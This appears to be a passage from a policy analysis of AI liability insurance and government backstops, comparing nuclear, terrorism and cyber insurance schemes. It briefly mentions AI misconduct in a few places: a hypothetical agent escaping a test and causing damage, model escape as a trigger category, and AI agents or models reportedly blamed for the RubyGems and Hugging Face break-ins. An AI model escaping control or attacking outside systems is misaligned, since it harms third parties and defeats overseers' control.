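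The nuclear industry has private insurance, and the limit on liability makes it easier to sell. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that supplies the first layer, will never owe the public more than $500 million for a site. It can charge a modest premium because the reactor owners cover the next $15 billion. To create a second layer of the same size, five AI developers would each have to promise $3 billion.

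### Whether a cheap promise makes people careless or displaces private cover

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's backstop, which is worth a good deal to them. If an attack like the one in the right-hand column above had a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, the government's expected payment would be $374 million a year. Insurers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025 and had no certified attack to pay for. That is only slightly more than the cost of September 11 in today's money, so one similar attack in those 23 years would have used up nearly all of it.

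Congress has in effect tested whether the government was covering risk that private insurers could take on. Under a 2015 law, the industry-wide loss needed to trigger the programme rose in steps from $100 million to $200 million by 2020. Growing premiums have since pushed up insurers' deductibles, whose average total was calculated at $48.5 billion for 2024 and $58.7 billion for 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury saw no disruption as this risk moved to private insurers. This suggests that the earlier, more generous terms had displaced some private cover, at least for smaller losses. It offers little evidence about the largest losses, which the department still thinks the private market could not handle alone.

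Reinsurers have returned more slowly. They sell much more terrorism cover than in 2002, but it has not grown as fast as cover for natural disasters. They may be losing customers to free federal reinsurance. They may also find hurricanes easier to price than terrorist attacks. The department's data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

The deductible also encourages companies to use their own captive insurers, which can shift more of a loss to the government. Suppose a property company pays its captive $10 million a year for $1 billion of cover including terrorism, and the captive has no other business. Because the deductible is based on premiums, it is only $2 million. If an attack destroys the property, the captive pays $202 million and the government pays $798 million. A large insurer with $5 billion of premiums would bear the whole $1 billion. Captives earned $17.4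 billion of eligible premiums in 2025, about 5% of the total. Tying the deductible to the amount of cover instead of premiums would remove this advantage.

Moral hazard is harder to find in the terrorism figures. Owners have a reason to protect a vulnerable building if it costs more to insure. But about 31% of American insurers charge nothing extra for terrorism cover within a broader policy, so their customers lack that incentive. The government's free reinsurance probably helps to keep that price at zero. Recoupment does not restore the incentive, because the surcharge is the same for guarded and unguarded buildings. However, most owners can do little to stop a terrorist, and their carelessness would rarely cause an attack. Even a large subsidy might therefore do little harm in terrorism insurance, but much more where the insured company controls the danger, as an AI developer does.

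Reactor owners do control the danger, so the nuclear scheme is a better test of moral hazard. Trout argues that a cap on liability need not create moral hazard if it exceeds what the company could pay, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. The Price-Anderson cap is far below what a rich reactor owner could pay. If a company worth $20 billion owned ten reactors and one of them caused a catastrophe, it would owe at most $1.66 billion in assessments, the same as if the accident had happened at a competitor's plant. Without the act, it could lose the full $20 billion.

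That doesn't prove owners take less care. The company would still lose a very valuable reactor, and could lose its licences and face years of hostile regulation. Those losses are probably a stronger reason for caution than the assessment. An AI developer whose model harmed outsiders might lose much less of its own property, since the model would still work.

The three schemes differ most in what the government has promised and what it charges.

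| | Price-Anderson Act (US, 1957) | Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (US, 2002) | Pool Re (UK, 1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Investors feared unlimited liability for accidents | Insurers and reinsurers excluded terrorism after September 11 | Reinsurers withdrew after a bombing in London |
| Who pays first | Private insurers up to $500 million per site, then all reactor owners up to about $15.8 billion | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly eligible premiums | The insurer's retention, then the pool's savings and reinsurance |
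| What brings in the government | Damage above about $16 billion and a decision by Congress | Certification by the Treasury Secretary and more than $200 million of insured losses | Certification by the Treasury or a tribunal, and a pool that has run out of money |
| What the government promises | To consider further relief | 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible, until total losses reach $100 billion | A loan for whatever the pool cannot pay |
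| What it charges | No premium for the cap on liability | Nothing in advance, but surcharges on commercial policies afterwards | A yearly payment from the pool |
| What it has paid | Nothing for Three Mile Island, where insurers paid $71 million | Nothing, because no attack has been certified | Nothing, because the pool has paid every claim itself |

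## Proposals for a government backstop for AI

The nuclear and terrorism schemes would cover few AI disasters, because most would not involve a reactor or a terrorist attack. Several authors have therefore designed backstops for AI. They mostly agree that private money should pay first, but disagree about what the government should charge for a backstop and whether it should offer one yet.

### The designs

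*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of cover. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, the industry would run a pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The proposal draws on crop insurance, flood reinsurance and medical malpractice insurance, as well as the schemes for nuclear power and terrorism. Stetler expects it to reveal new dangers earlier as well as limit the financial damage.

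*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes applying a version of the Price-Anderson Act to AI products more generally, with its own pricing model and oversight. Its examples include self-driving cars and risk-management tools in health care. Ordinary insurers can usually cover losses from a hospital's error or a car crash, and some already cover AI mistakes. A public scheme this broad could therefore take business from private insurers.

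Trout and colleagues sketch a tower of cover in which conventional insurers pay first, then a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds, and finally the government. They think private markets could just about absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars. That is far more than the roughly $500 million those markets might cover for one developer, so the larger figure presumably includes payments by many insurers to many policyholders.

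The CSIS paper also makes insurers the first layer and the industry the second, but would have Congress prepare the federal layer now and authorize it only once there are data on AI losses. Both papers come from interested parties. A backstop would limit the losses of AI insurers such as AIUC, where Trout works. The CSIS paper also recommends independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. Its sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, promotes such organizations.

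CSIS puts the private layers at roughly $500 million from insurers and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, citing Trout and colleagues. In their paper, however, $500 million from insurers and about $13 billion from the industry are the layers of the American nuclear scheme. The "low tens of billions" is their estimate of what private markets could bear, and they describe the proportions in their diagram of AI insurance layers as illustrative. The figures therefore don't show what AI developers could pay. Both papers also describe a federal layer on top of the nuclear scheme, but American law no longer guarantees any federal money there, so a guaranteed state layer for AI would go further than the scheme it copies.

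### One accident of $100 billion

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year of an AI accident that costs $100 billion. Private insurers pay the first $0.5 billion, the AI industry pays the next $19.5 billion, and the state pays the other $80 billion. The last column shows what each would save, on average, if a precaution halved the chance of the accident.

| Who pays | Share of the loss | Expected yearly cost | Yearly saving from halving the chance |
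|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| AI industry | $19.5 billion | $97.5 million | $48.75 million |
| State | $80 billion | $400 million | $200 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $500 million | $250 million |

A state that charges nothing for its layer takes on four-fifths of the expected cost for free. This also weakens the incentive to take precautions. If halving the chance of a catastrophe costs $120 million a year, it is worth doing for society as a whole, but the industry and its insurers would save only $50 million a year, so they would not do it.

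A flat fee of $400 million a year would repay taxpayers on average but would not change these incentives, because developers would owe the same amount with or without the precaution. To change them, the fee would have to fall with the risk. If halving the chance of a loss cut the fee to $200 million, the industry and its insurers would save the full $250 million and would have reason to spend the $120 million.

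Even the full fee would be far less than private investors would charge. If they wanted an 8% return, they would charge about $6.4 billion a year for tying up $80 billion. The government could charge $400 million a year and break even on average, because it can borrow after an accident instead of setting money aside beforehand. But an accident with these odds happens about once in 200 years, and taxpayers would carry the risk in the meantime.

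Congress would also have to decide whether to cap the government's layer. If the accident cost $1 trillion and the government had promised only $80 billion, the victims would still bear $900 billion. An unlimited promise would protect them, but nobody could say how much the government had committed.

### Fees for training runs

Trout's 2024 indemnity programme comes closest to charging for risk. Every company that trained a model with more than a set amount of effective compute would have to join. Effective compute is the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a standard, so a run with methods twice as efficient as the standard counts double. The government would set the fee for each run using the expert survey described earlier. If a disaster caused losses too large for anyone to insure, the government would pay what the developer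 owed.

Developers would pay the fee directly to the government, not through an insurer, so the company that controls the danger would bear it. Trout thinks the fee would also guide companies better than Weil's punitive damages for near misses, because developers could see from the survey questions which disasters worry the government. A company facing an unpredictable damages award might decide that it was safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing accidents.

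Trout criticizes the fees that American reactor owners paid for federal indemnity. The government multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an owner could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. But the sample survey question in Trout's own proposal has a similar weakness. Experts would estimate how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of compute, so two developers that used the same amount of compute would pay much the same fee, even if one guarded its model far better. To reward the more careful developer, the survey would have to cover each company's safeguards, which outside experts may know little about.

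Trout would spend some of the fee revenue on the shared safety research that developers tend to underfund, using a method called quadratic funding. Developers choose which research projects to support, and the government tops up each project according to a formula that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019. If *n* developers contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

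and the government pays the difference between *F* and what the developers gave.

The $60 million research programme in the earlier example of a mutual would save each of five developers about $17 million a year. Under the formula, each has to give only $2.4 million for the programme to be fully funded, since (5 × √2.4)² = 60. The developers pay $12 million in total and the government adds $48 million. If one developer dropped out, the programme would receive only $38.4 million, so that company would risk losing its own $17 million saving. A project that only one developer supports gets no top-up.

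The formula makes up for the benefit that spills over to rivals. When five companies contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them adds about $5 to the project. A developer that receives a fifth of the benefit therefore has as much reason to contribute as if it funded the project alone and kept all the benefit.

It is also open to cheating. A developer that gave $10 million in its own name would attract no public money, but if it split the same sum among five false names, the total would grow to $50 million. Two developers could also agree to support each other's favourite projects. Trout acknowledges that the system needs defences against fraud and collusion. With so few frontier developers, false names should be easy to catch, but private agreements would be much harder to detect.

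Money that the government spends on research cannot also pay victims. In the $100 billion example, the state would collect $400 million a year, spend some of it on research, and still have to borrow nearly $80 billion after the accident. Trout accepts this because the fee is mainly a tax on risk rather than a way to build up savings. The spending could still be worthwhile. If the $60 million programme cut the chance of the accident by a third, the state's expected cost would fall by about $133 million a year, well above its $48 million contribution.

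### What counts as an AI catastrophe

A backstop needs a trigger that a court or an official can apply quickly. CSIS points out that this is fairly easy for nuclear power, where a single federal agency monitors only about a hundred reactors at known locations. AI, by contrast, runs in millions of business processes, and a single fault can do damage in thousands of places.

Trout suggests defining a "Critical AI Occurrence" by criteria such as cost, type of technical failure, type of threat (a biological weapon, for example) and whether critical infrastructure was affected. The definition would include events that could easily have caused a catastrophe but did not. Including near misses may suit a liability rule, but a backstop pays for actual losses, and officials would waste time arguing about what might have happened.

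Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would let a judge halt a dangerous model, has a narrower definition. According to Truthout, the danger would have to meet the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage and involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The table shows how that list, a broader trigger and the existing terrorism programme would apply to four hypothetical events.

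| Event | Any loss above $20 billion in which AI played a part | The bill's list of dangers, above $1 billion | Terrorism programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update makes payment software fail, costing $40 billion | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| An AI agent escapes from a test and does $5 billion of damage | Does not pay | Pays | Does not pay |
| A criminal gang uses a model to hold companies to ransom, costing $40 billion | Pays | Pays | Does not pay |
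| A terrorist group uses a model for a cyberattack, costing $40 billion | Pays | Pays | Pays, if the Treasury Secretary certifies it |

The bill's list does not include the faulty update, although insurers fear that kind of shared failure more than almost any other. The broad trigger includes it, but people could argue for years about whether AI "played a part" in an attack that the criminals might have managed without it. In the last row, two programmes could pay for the same loss, so the law would have to specify which pays first.

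Disputes over the wording of an insurance policy can last for years. In 2017 the malware NotPetya disabled computers at the drug company Merck, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. The dispute concerned roughly $1.4 billion. Merck won in court and again on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case. Many of the hospitals and small firms caught up in an AI catastrophe could not survive as long a wait as Merck did.

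The unclear exclusion helped Merck, because American courts usually read those in the customer's favour. A company claiming public money under an unclear statute could not count on the same treatment. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify in advance the type of model failure, the total loss and the authority that certifies the event. Otherwise, it expects lawsuits to take up the programme's first ten years. However, legislators who define the event precisely may leave out the disaster that actually happens.

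Whoever certifies the event has to establish what caused it. After the attack on RubyGems, researchers blamed OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI was still investigating months later. The developer often holds the best evidence, and it may want to deny responsibility for a loss it would have to pay for itself and claim responsibility for one large enough that the government would pay. A Treasury Secretary would also face political pressure, since certifying an event could commit the government to $80 billion and mean blaming one of the country's most valuable companies. Congress could limit delays by setting a deadline and allowing appeals to a tribunal, as Britain does for terrorism.

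### Misuse and models that anyone can download

Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse of AI, partly because of third-party moral hazard. A gang may demand a larger ransom from a company it knows is insured, so the cover encourages the crime. They conclude that insurance cannot replace law enforcement.

A backstop that excluded misuse would not cover some of the worst disasters, including an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design. It would also excuse developers from responsibility for a danger they can reduce, for example by filtering requests. But a developer that had to pay for everything criminals did with its model would be paying for attacks it could hardly have prevented. As a compromise, the state could pay the victims of misuse and charge each developer according to how much its model helps an attacker.

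Open-weight models make this harder, because anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The developer cannot monitor or recall those copies, so an insurer has little to inspect after the release. The developer would still pay Trout's fee, which is due when the company trains the model. The experts could also estimate a higher risk for a model whose weights the developer planned to release.

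But a developer in another country would not pay an American fee. If its model caused a disaster in the United States, Congress could let the backstop pay the victims, but American developers would then be covering a foreign rival's accident. Otherwise, the victims would get nothing from the backstop, even though they had no more control over who trained the model than victims of an American developer's model would.

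### Who should pay the private share

A backstop can protect either the company that caused the harm or the insurers of those who suffered it. A scheme like the nuclear one protects the company. One like the American terrorism programme would reimburse the victims' insurers and might recover the money through a surcharge on ordinary commercial policies, so businesses that never used AI could have to help pay for an AI company's accident.

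CSIS calls its proposal "TRIA-style", after the terrorism law, but later says Price-Anderson is the better template because it leaves the industry with a financial stake in preventing losses. It also says an AI scheme would need a new way to divide the private share among model developers, cloud providers and the businesses that use the models, but it does not specify one.

Trout proposes making the developer solely responsible to victims, because it can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Trout and colleagues add that such rules normally determine only whom victims may sue. The developer could still recover money from a cloud provider whose poor security let a model escape, or from a deployer that switched off a safeguard. Who ultimately paid would depend on their contracts, an arrangement that favours the stronger party. That would often be the developer, since only a few companies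 sell frontier models.

If the law instead divided the private share among the companies, they would argue over the proportions after every accident. Congress could reduce these disputes by making the developer pay victims immediately and letting an arbitrator divide the cost later.

### What the state could ask in return

If the government promises a backstop before an accident, it has some bargaining power that it would not have during a crisis. Trout and colleagues suggest that it could demand better security, more disclosure and premiums, and use the premiums to help people cope with disruption from AI. They report that the government has earned modest net revenue from the nuclear scheme.

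The government could also give insurers information they cannot get elsewhere. Its security agencies can test in secret how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a protected network. Trout and colleagues propose sharing summary scores from these tests with insurers, who could use them to set premiums without seeing the dangerous details.

The conditions of cover are awkward to enforce. If a developer hid a bad test result and the state cancelled its cover after an accident, the victims would lose their compensation because of the developer's dishonesty. The state could instead pay the victims and then reclaim the money from the developer, which would give developers more reason to be honest. But it could recover only what the developer had, so inspections before an accident would still matter more than penalties afterwards.

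A voluntary scheme might not attract the companies that most need inspecting. A rich developer that expected the government to rescue it anyway could refuse both the conditions and the fee. Trout's programme avoids this by making participation compulsory for every company above the compute threshold.

### Whether a bailout already exists

The main argument for a formal scheme is that an informal one already exists. Trout argues that a government cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. If companies and their lenders expect a rescue, they take more risk, and the government collects nothing for bearing that risk.

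Suppose that, without any scheme, there is a 60% chance that Congress would still pay the $80 billion in the earlier example. Taxpayers then already bear an expected cost of $240 million a year. A formal promise without a fee would raise this to $400 million. A fee of $400 million a year would reduce it to zero on average, provided the government kept the money. The chance of a bailout therefore supports a backstop only if it charges for the risk.

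The argument is also stronger for some rescues than for others. A government could compensate the victims, take over their claims against the developer and let the developer go bankrupt. The developer's shareholders would lose as much as they would have without public money, so they would have little reason to welcome risk. Companies have more reason to be careless if they expect the government to keep them in business. That expectation is most plausible for companies whose failure would drag down the stock market or their lenders.

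Two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, want to rule out a rescue of that kind. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes their draft resolution, which would declare that Congress must refuse extra funds or exceptional regulatory support to companies and financial institutions facing insolvency because of stress in the AI market, and must support "all harmed Americans instead". They had not introduced it by October 28, 2026, but Casar wanted an early vote if Democrats won the House, which they later did.

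The resolution concerns a financial collapse like that of 2008, after heavy borrowing to build data centres, and does not deal with the cost of a cyberattack or an escaped model. A backstop that paid victims would be consistent with its wording, but one that kept the responsible developer solvent might meet the same opposition. The resolution would not bind Congress, which could still approve a bailout in a crisis, so it does little to remove the expectation of a bailout that worries Trout.

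### Whether to promise anything now

A free backstop could make a developer much less careful. Suppose one of five equally large developers is worth $50 billion and causes the $100 billion accident. Without a backstop, it would lose everything. If the scheme settled all claims against it and the five shared the industry's layer equally, it would owe $3.9 billion, less than a tenth of what it would otherwise lose. Each competitor would owe the same amount, however careful it had been.

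The people asking for a backstop may gain from it. Some industry officials have called for the American government to provide one for AI liability, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some industry figures consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

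Cyber insurance had a similar debate. In June 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended studying whether catastrophic cyberattacks called for federal insurance. Lloyd's of London wanted a narrow backstop, perhaps for infrastructure failures and attacks by foreign states, which insurers were reluctant to cover. A society of corporate risk managers wanted one for every sector of the economy. Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* interprets the risk managers' proposal as a request for a subsidy to buy more cover, and suggests that Lloyd's may have feared competition with its own emergency fund. Companies that sell security software urged the government to make products like theirs compulsory.

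A backstop that began above $20 billion would displace little private AI insurance, because nobody sells a developer close to that much cover. Private insurers might eventually carry more of the risk if Abraham and Sharkey are right that a market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. But a $100 billion accident can remain possible however well insurers cover ordinary losses, and a promise to pay for it has a cost every year even if the accident never happens. CSIS is therefore too generous in replying that the federal layer would never pay out if the private market grew, and so would cost nothing.

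Trout would either set an expiry date for the programme or gradually shift more of the risk to private companies. The terrorism programme shows that the gradual shift is more realistic. Congress has repeatedly extended that programme, which began as a temporary measure, but it has also raised the losses that insurers must bear before the government pays.

CSIS's plan to wait for data could help avoid mistakes in the backstop's terms, which would be harder to correct once companies relied on them. However, a database of AI incidents will mostly contain small ones. It could show how often chatbots give bad advice but would reveal little about a $100 billion accident.

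Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest borrowing the terrorism programme's annual data call. Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes an imaginary attack, and insurers estimate their losses and how much of them the government would cover. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

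An AI version of the exercise could describe a faulty update or an escaped agent. One earlier exercise estimated that an attack on nuclear power plants would cause losses above $240 billion, more than twice the total at which federal terrorism payments stop. Legislators would want to know about such a shortfall before they chose a ceiling on payments for AI losses. But the exercise estimates the size of a loss and not its probability, so it would not be enough to set a fee. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI disaster might set off others and grow far beyond a typical terrorist attack, but they think the only way to learn what insurers can estimate is to try.

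Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* predicts no quick progress on the competing AI bills in Congress, so there is time for several such exercises before any vote on a backstop.

China has moved sooner, though with a different aim. On March 2, 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, which named AI a priority alongside computer chips, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. CSIS reports that the guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialized insurance, starting in the Beijing and Shanghai regions and the Greater Bay Area in the south. The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed a copyright, used someone's likeness or damaged a reputation.

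CSIS presents this as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, and notes that premiums for technology insurance in China grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for insurance as a whole. That growth came before the guidelines, so it isn't evidence that they work. The known products cover fairly ordinary lawsuits. A reserve that helps insurers sell more of them falls far short of a promise to pay $80 billion after a catastrophe, although a government that owns the largest insurer might find it hard to refuse to pay.

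## Whether insurance has made dangerous industries safer

Proposals to insure AI developers, with or without a government backstop, assume that an insurer with its own money at stake will make its customers more careful. Advocates cite industries where insurers inspected companies and set standards, and accidents declined. But accidents can decline for many reasons. The effect of insurance is the difference between the number of accidents that happened and the number that would have happened if the same companies had faced lawsuits, competitors and public inspectors but had no insurance.

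Overall accident figures rarely show that difference. Trout says that insurers' crash ratings and their campaign for compulsory airbags contributed to a 90% drop in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But in 1959, according to CSIS, insurers founded the American institute that produces those ratings, so it existed for only the last two-fifths of the century. Roads, brakes and emergency medicine also improved. The ratings probably saved many lives, but we cannot work out how many from the 90% figure.

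### Nuclear power and its two sets of inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers can add a surcharge to a plant's premium if the plant scores poorly in an inspection by the insurer's engineers. Trout reports that these scores correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the operators' own inspection body. The correlation with the index is better evidence that the engineers can recognize a dangerous plant themselves, because they could have read the NRC's reports, but the institute usually keeps its index private.

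The surcharge gives owners only a weak reason to act on what the engineers find. It is at most about $600,000 a year on the average premium. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day. Its owner would lose more from a one-day shutdown ordered by the NRC than from a year of the highest surcharge.

American Nuclear Insurers also refunds some premiums through an "industry credit rating plan". *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the NRC by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), lists the refunds up to 2018. They depend on the claims record of the whole industry, so an owner that makes its plant safer shares the reward with every other owner. The plan encourages owners to watch one another more than it rewards any one of them for taking care.

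The operators' institute has put more direct pressure on its members. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer. The institute is not an insurer, but plant owners must belong to it to stay in NEIL, the mutual that provides the cover their licences require. Insurance therefore gave the institute more leverage, as did the possibility that the NRC would act on its warnings.

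Trout writes that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen more than tenfold, thanks in large part to insurers. The claim is plausible but hard to test. Private insurers had covered reactors for 22 years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so their presence alone was not enough to prevent it. The operators' institute and compulsory clean-up insurance both followed the accident, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Researchers also cannot compare insured reactors with uninsured ones, because every commercial reactor must have insurance. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, treats the system as a partnership between the federal government, insurers and power companies. The nuclear record is good evidence that insurers can usefully supplement a strong regulator, but it offers little evidence of how they would perform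 without one.

### Cyber insurance and the security questionnaire

Cyber insurers mostly worked without a strong regulator, because federal laws covered only a few sectors, such as health care and finance. Their record is therefore closer to a test of insurance on its own.

Insurers had a modest early success in the 1990s, when many people feared that computers would fail in 2000 because older software stored only the last two digits of a year. According to Trout, insurers excluded such losses and pressed their customers to fix the software. Customers had a deadline and knew which fault to look for, two advantages that companies defending themselves against hackers lack.

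The modern cyber insurance market grew out of lawsuits. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information, and many of those people sued. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy professor Josephine Wolff explain that insurers responded by selling cover for the legal costs, and later added other losses such as ransomware. They cite a 2015 study in which the average breach cost a company $1.07 million in legal expenses but only $170,000 to notify the people affected.

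By 2012 the American government hoped that this market would do much of a regulator's work, and the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand it. In theory, insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. They could also revise their terms every year, much faster than a government could change its rules.

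Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurance didn't make companies more secure. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires and did not test their customers' systems. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data and uses multi-factor authentication, even if the encryption is badly set up and some old accounts still need only a password. Because the answers revealed so little, most insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry.

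Such prices can leave a company less careful than it would be without insurance. Suppose a retailer expects to lose $300,000 a year to hackers, and a better security system would cost $100,000 a year and halve the losses. An uninsured retailer would buy the system because it would save $150,000 in losses. If a policy pays $250,000 of the expected losses and its price does not depend on security, the system saves the retailer only $25,000, so the retailer does not buy it. If the premium did reflect the retailer's security, it would fall by about $125,000 with the better system, which would make the system worth buying.

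Competition helps explain why insurers did not inspect more thoroughly. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients, who could switch to another insurer. A thorough inspection may also benefit a rival. If it costs $20,000 and prevents $15,000 of claims a year, the insurer saves money only if the customer stays for at least two years. A competitor that has spent nothing on inspections can offer a lower price at the first renewal and win the customer, who is now safer to insure.

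Cyber insurers also found it cheaper to limit lawsuits than to prevent breaches. After a breach, an insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation, and they may keep its findings out of writing so that victims cannot use them in court. The insurer then has no record of which safeguards failed. According to Trout, lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from telling the hacked company what they found, so the company could not learn from the breach.

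Other kinds of insurance have the same problem. Trout cites research showing that insurers who cover employment claims mostly coach employers on avoiding lawsuits and do less to improve the workplace. In the hiring case, such an insurer might advise the 5,000 employers to document their decisions more carefully, which would help them in court but not stop the software from marking down older applicants.

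Insurance that covers ransoms can encourage kidnapping as well as cyberattacks, and Trout mentions anecdotal evidence that banning kidnap insurance reduced kidnappings. Where kidnap insurance is legal, a few insurers dominate the market and have worked hard to discourage kidnapping. Insurers in a crowded market have less reason to discourage crime, because each may want to settle its own customer's claim quickly, even if the ransom pays for an attack on another insurer's customer.

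Ransomware claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff take insurers' surprise as proof of how little they understood the risk. Trout blames the pandemic for the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021, since the sudden move to working from home left many networks exposed. The pandemic may explain the size of those losses, but it doesn't explain why claims had started to surge in 2019.

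### Whether cyber insurers only lacked information

Defenders of insurance reply that the cyber insurance market failed because it lacked reliable checks and shared data, which an AI market could build from the start. Trout says cyber insurers have begun scanning customers' systems continuously, sometimes with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Riedenstein also credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

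CSIS says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify customers' security, but also that insurers' demands determined what corporate security looked like in practice. These claims can both be true, because insurers can persuade thousands of companies to adopt a measure without knowing whether the companies use it properly or how many attacks it prevents.

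Cyber insurance is profitable, but that is weak evidence that it has improved security. An insurer can make money from careless customers by charging them enough and excluding the worst losses. A comparison of break-ins at insured companies and at similar uninsured ones would be better evidence, but neither Trout's article nor those by Schwarcz and Wolff include one.

Whether better technology can solve the problem depends on why the checks were weak. Scanning from outside avoids one obstacle, because it takes little of the customer's time and so gives the customer less reason to switch insurers. But an outside scan misses many weaknesses, such as employees who would give their passwords to a convincing caller. An AI insurer could similarly test a customer's chatbot over the internet, but it would need the developer's permission to examine a model used only inside the company, like the research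 model that OpenAI mainly blames for the Hugging Face break-in.

Sharing data is even harder when a record of a mistake can be used in court against the company that shares it. According to Trout, insurers have begun to pool data on some cyber losses through two industry groups. But if pooled data omits the cause of each loss, insurers can use it to set premiums while their customers still don't learn how to prevent similar losses.

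### Where researchers measured a change

Some of the clearest evidence comes from car insurance, and it is mixed. Trout cites a 2004 study of American traffic deaths that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought insurance. In a more recent study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, and became about 30% safer still after signing up. Cover alone seems to have made drivers less careful, while monitoring linked to the price made them more careful. But the monitored drivers had volunteered, and those who refused might have been harder to change.

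The evidence on pollution is also mixed. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, and at best made them slightly more careful. Insurance against larger accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. Trout attributes this to insurers working harder to prevent losses that could seriously hurt them. This is encouraging for AI catastrophes, but insurers can't check for the risk of one the way they can inspect a storage tank for rust. There are also too few AI catastrophes for researchers to count, as they can count leaks from tanks.

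Workplace insurance had a more impressive result. In the 1910s, new American laws made employers pay for workers' injuries, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, which Trout presents as a success for clear liability and insurance together. But the laws gave employers a reason to prevent injuries even without insurers' inspections, and factories were also buying newer machines. The decline is evidence for combining liability with insurance, but it does not show how much insurers contributed.

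Insurers helped make medicine safer mainly by sharing their claims records. American anaesthetists set up the Closed Claims Project in the 1980s to study resolved malpractice claims. An error that happens once in 100,000 operations would occur about once a decade at a hospital that performs 10,000 a year, too rarely for its doctors to see a pattern. A hundred such hospitals would together see about ten cases a year. Trout and colleagues say that the project used the claims records to improve practices, which contributed to a sharp drop in deaths and made insurance easier to get.

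The project probably deserves some of the credit, though monitors that warn of low blood oxygen also came into wide use in the 1980s. Malpractice files cannot settle the question, because they cover patients who made claims and not the many more whose operations went well. Still, the project got around the secrecy that hampered cyber insurers by using files from closed cases, which insurers and doctors have less reason to hide because they can do less legal damage. AI insurers could also share closed claims, although a lawsuit can take years and the model involved might be obsolete by the time it ends.

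### Trout's conditions and frontier AI

Trout uses cases like these to work out when insurance is likely to reduce harm. The table compares the nuclear and cyber markets, and frontier AI in late 2026, against the main conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Cyber insurance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover concentrated on a few customers | Yes, 95 reactors | No, a great many companies | Yes, a handful of developers |
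| Little competition on price | Yes, one pool covers claims from the public | No | No, several insurers compete |
| Large stakes for the insurer | Yes, $500 million per site | Rarely, because of low limits and exclusions | Rarely, since most AI policies stop at or below $50 million |
| Losses that insurers know how to prevent | Largely | Partly, but attackers adapt | Only for some accidents |
| Clear liability | Yes | Often disputed | Few precedents |

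Frontier AI clearly meets only the first condition. An insurer could afford to have specialists study five developers in depth, but not 5,000 employers that use AI to screen applicants. Unlike most small businesses, large developers also have the staff and records to answer detailed questions about their systems.

The sums at stake are still too small to get insurers' full attention. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of it. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is well above that, but if several insurers share it, each may have much less to lose. Insurers usually start small in a new market and learn from claims, but they cannot safely do that with catastrophes, so they tend to stay out unless a government intervenes.

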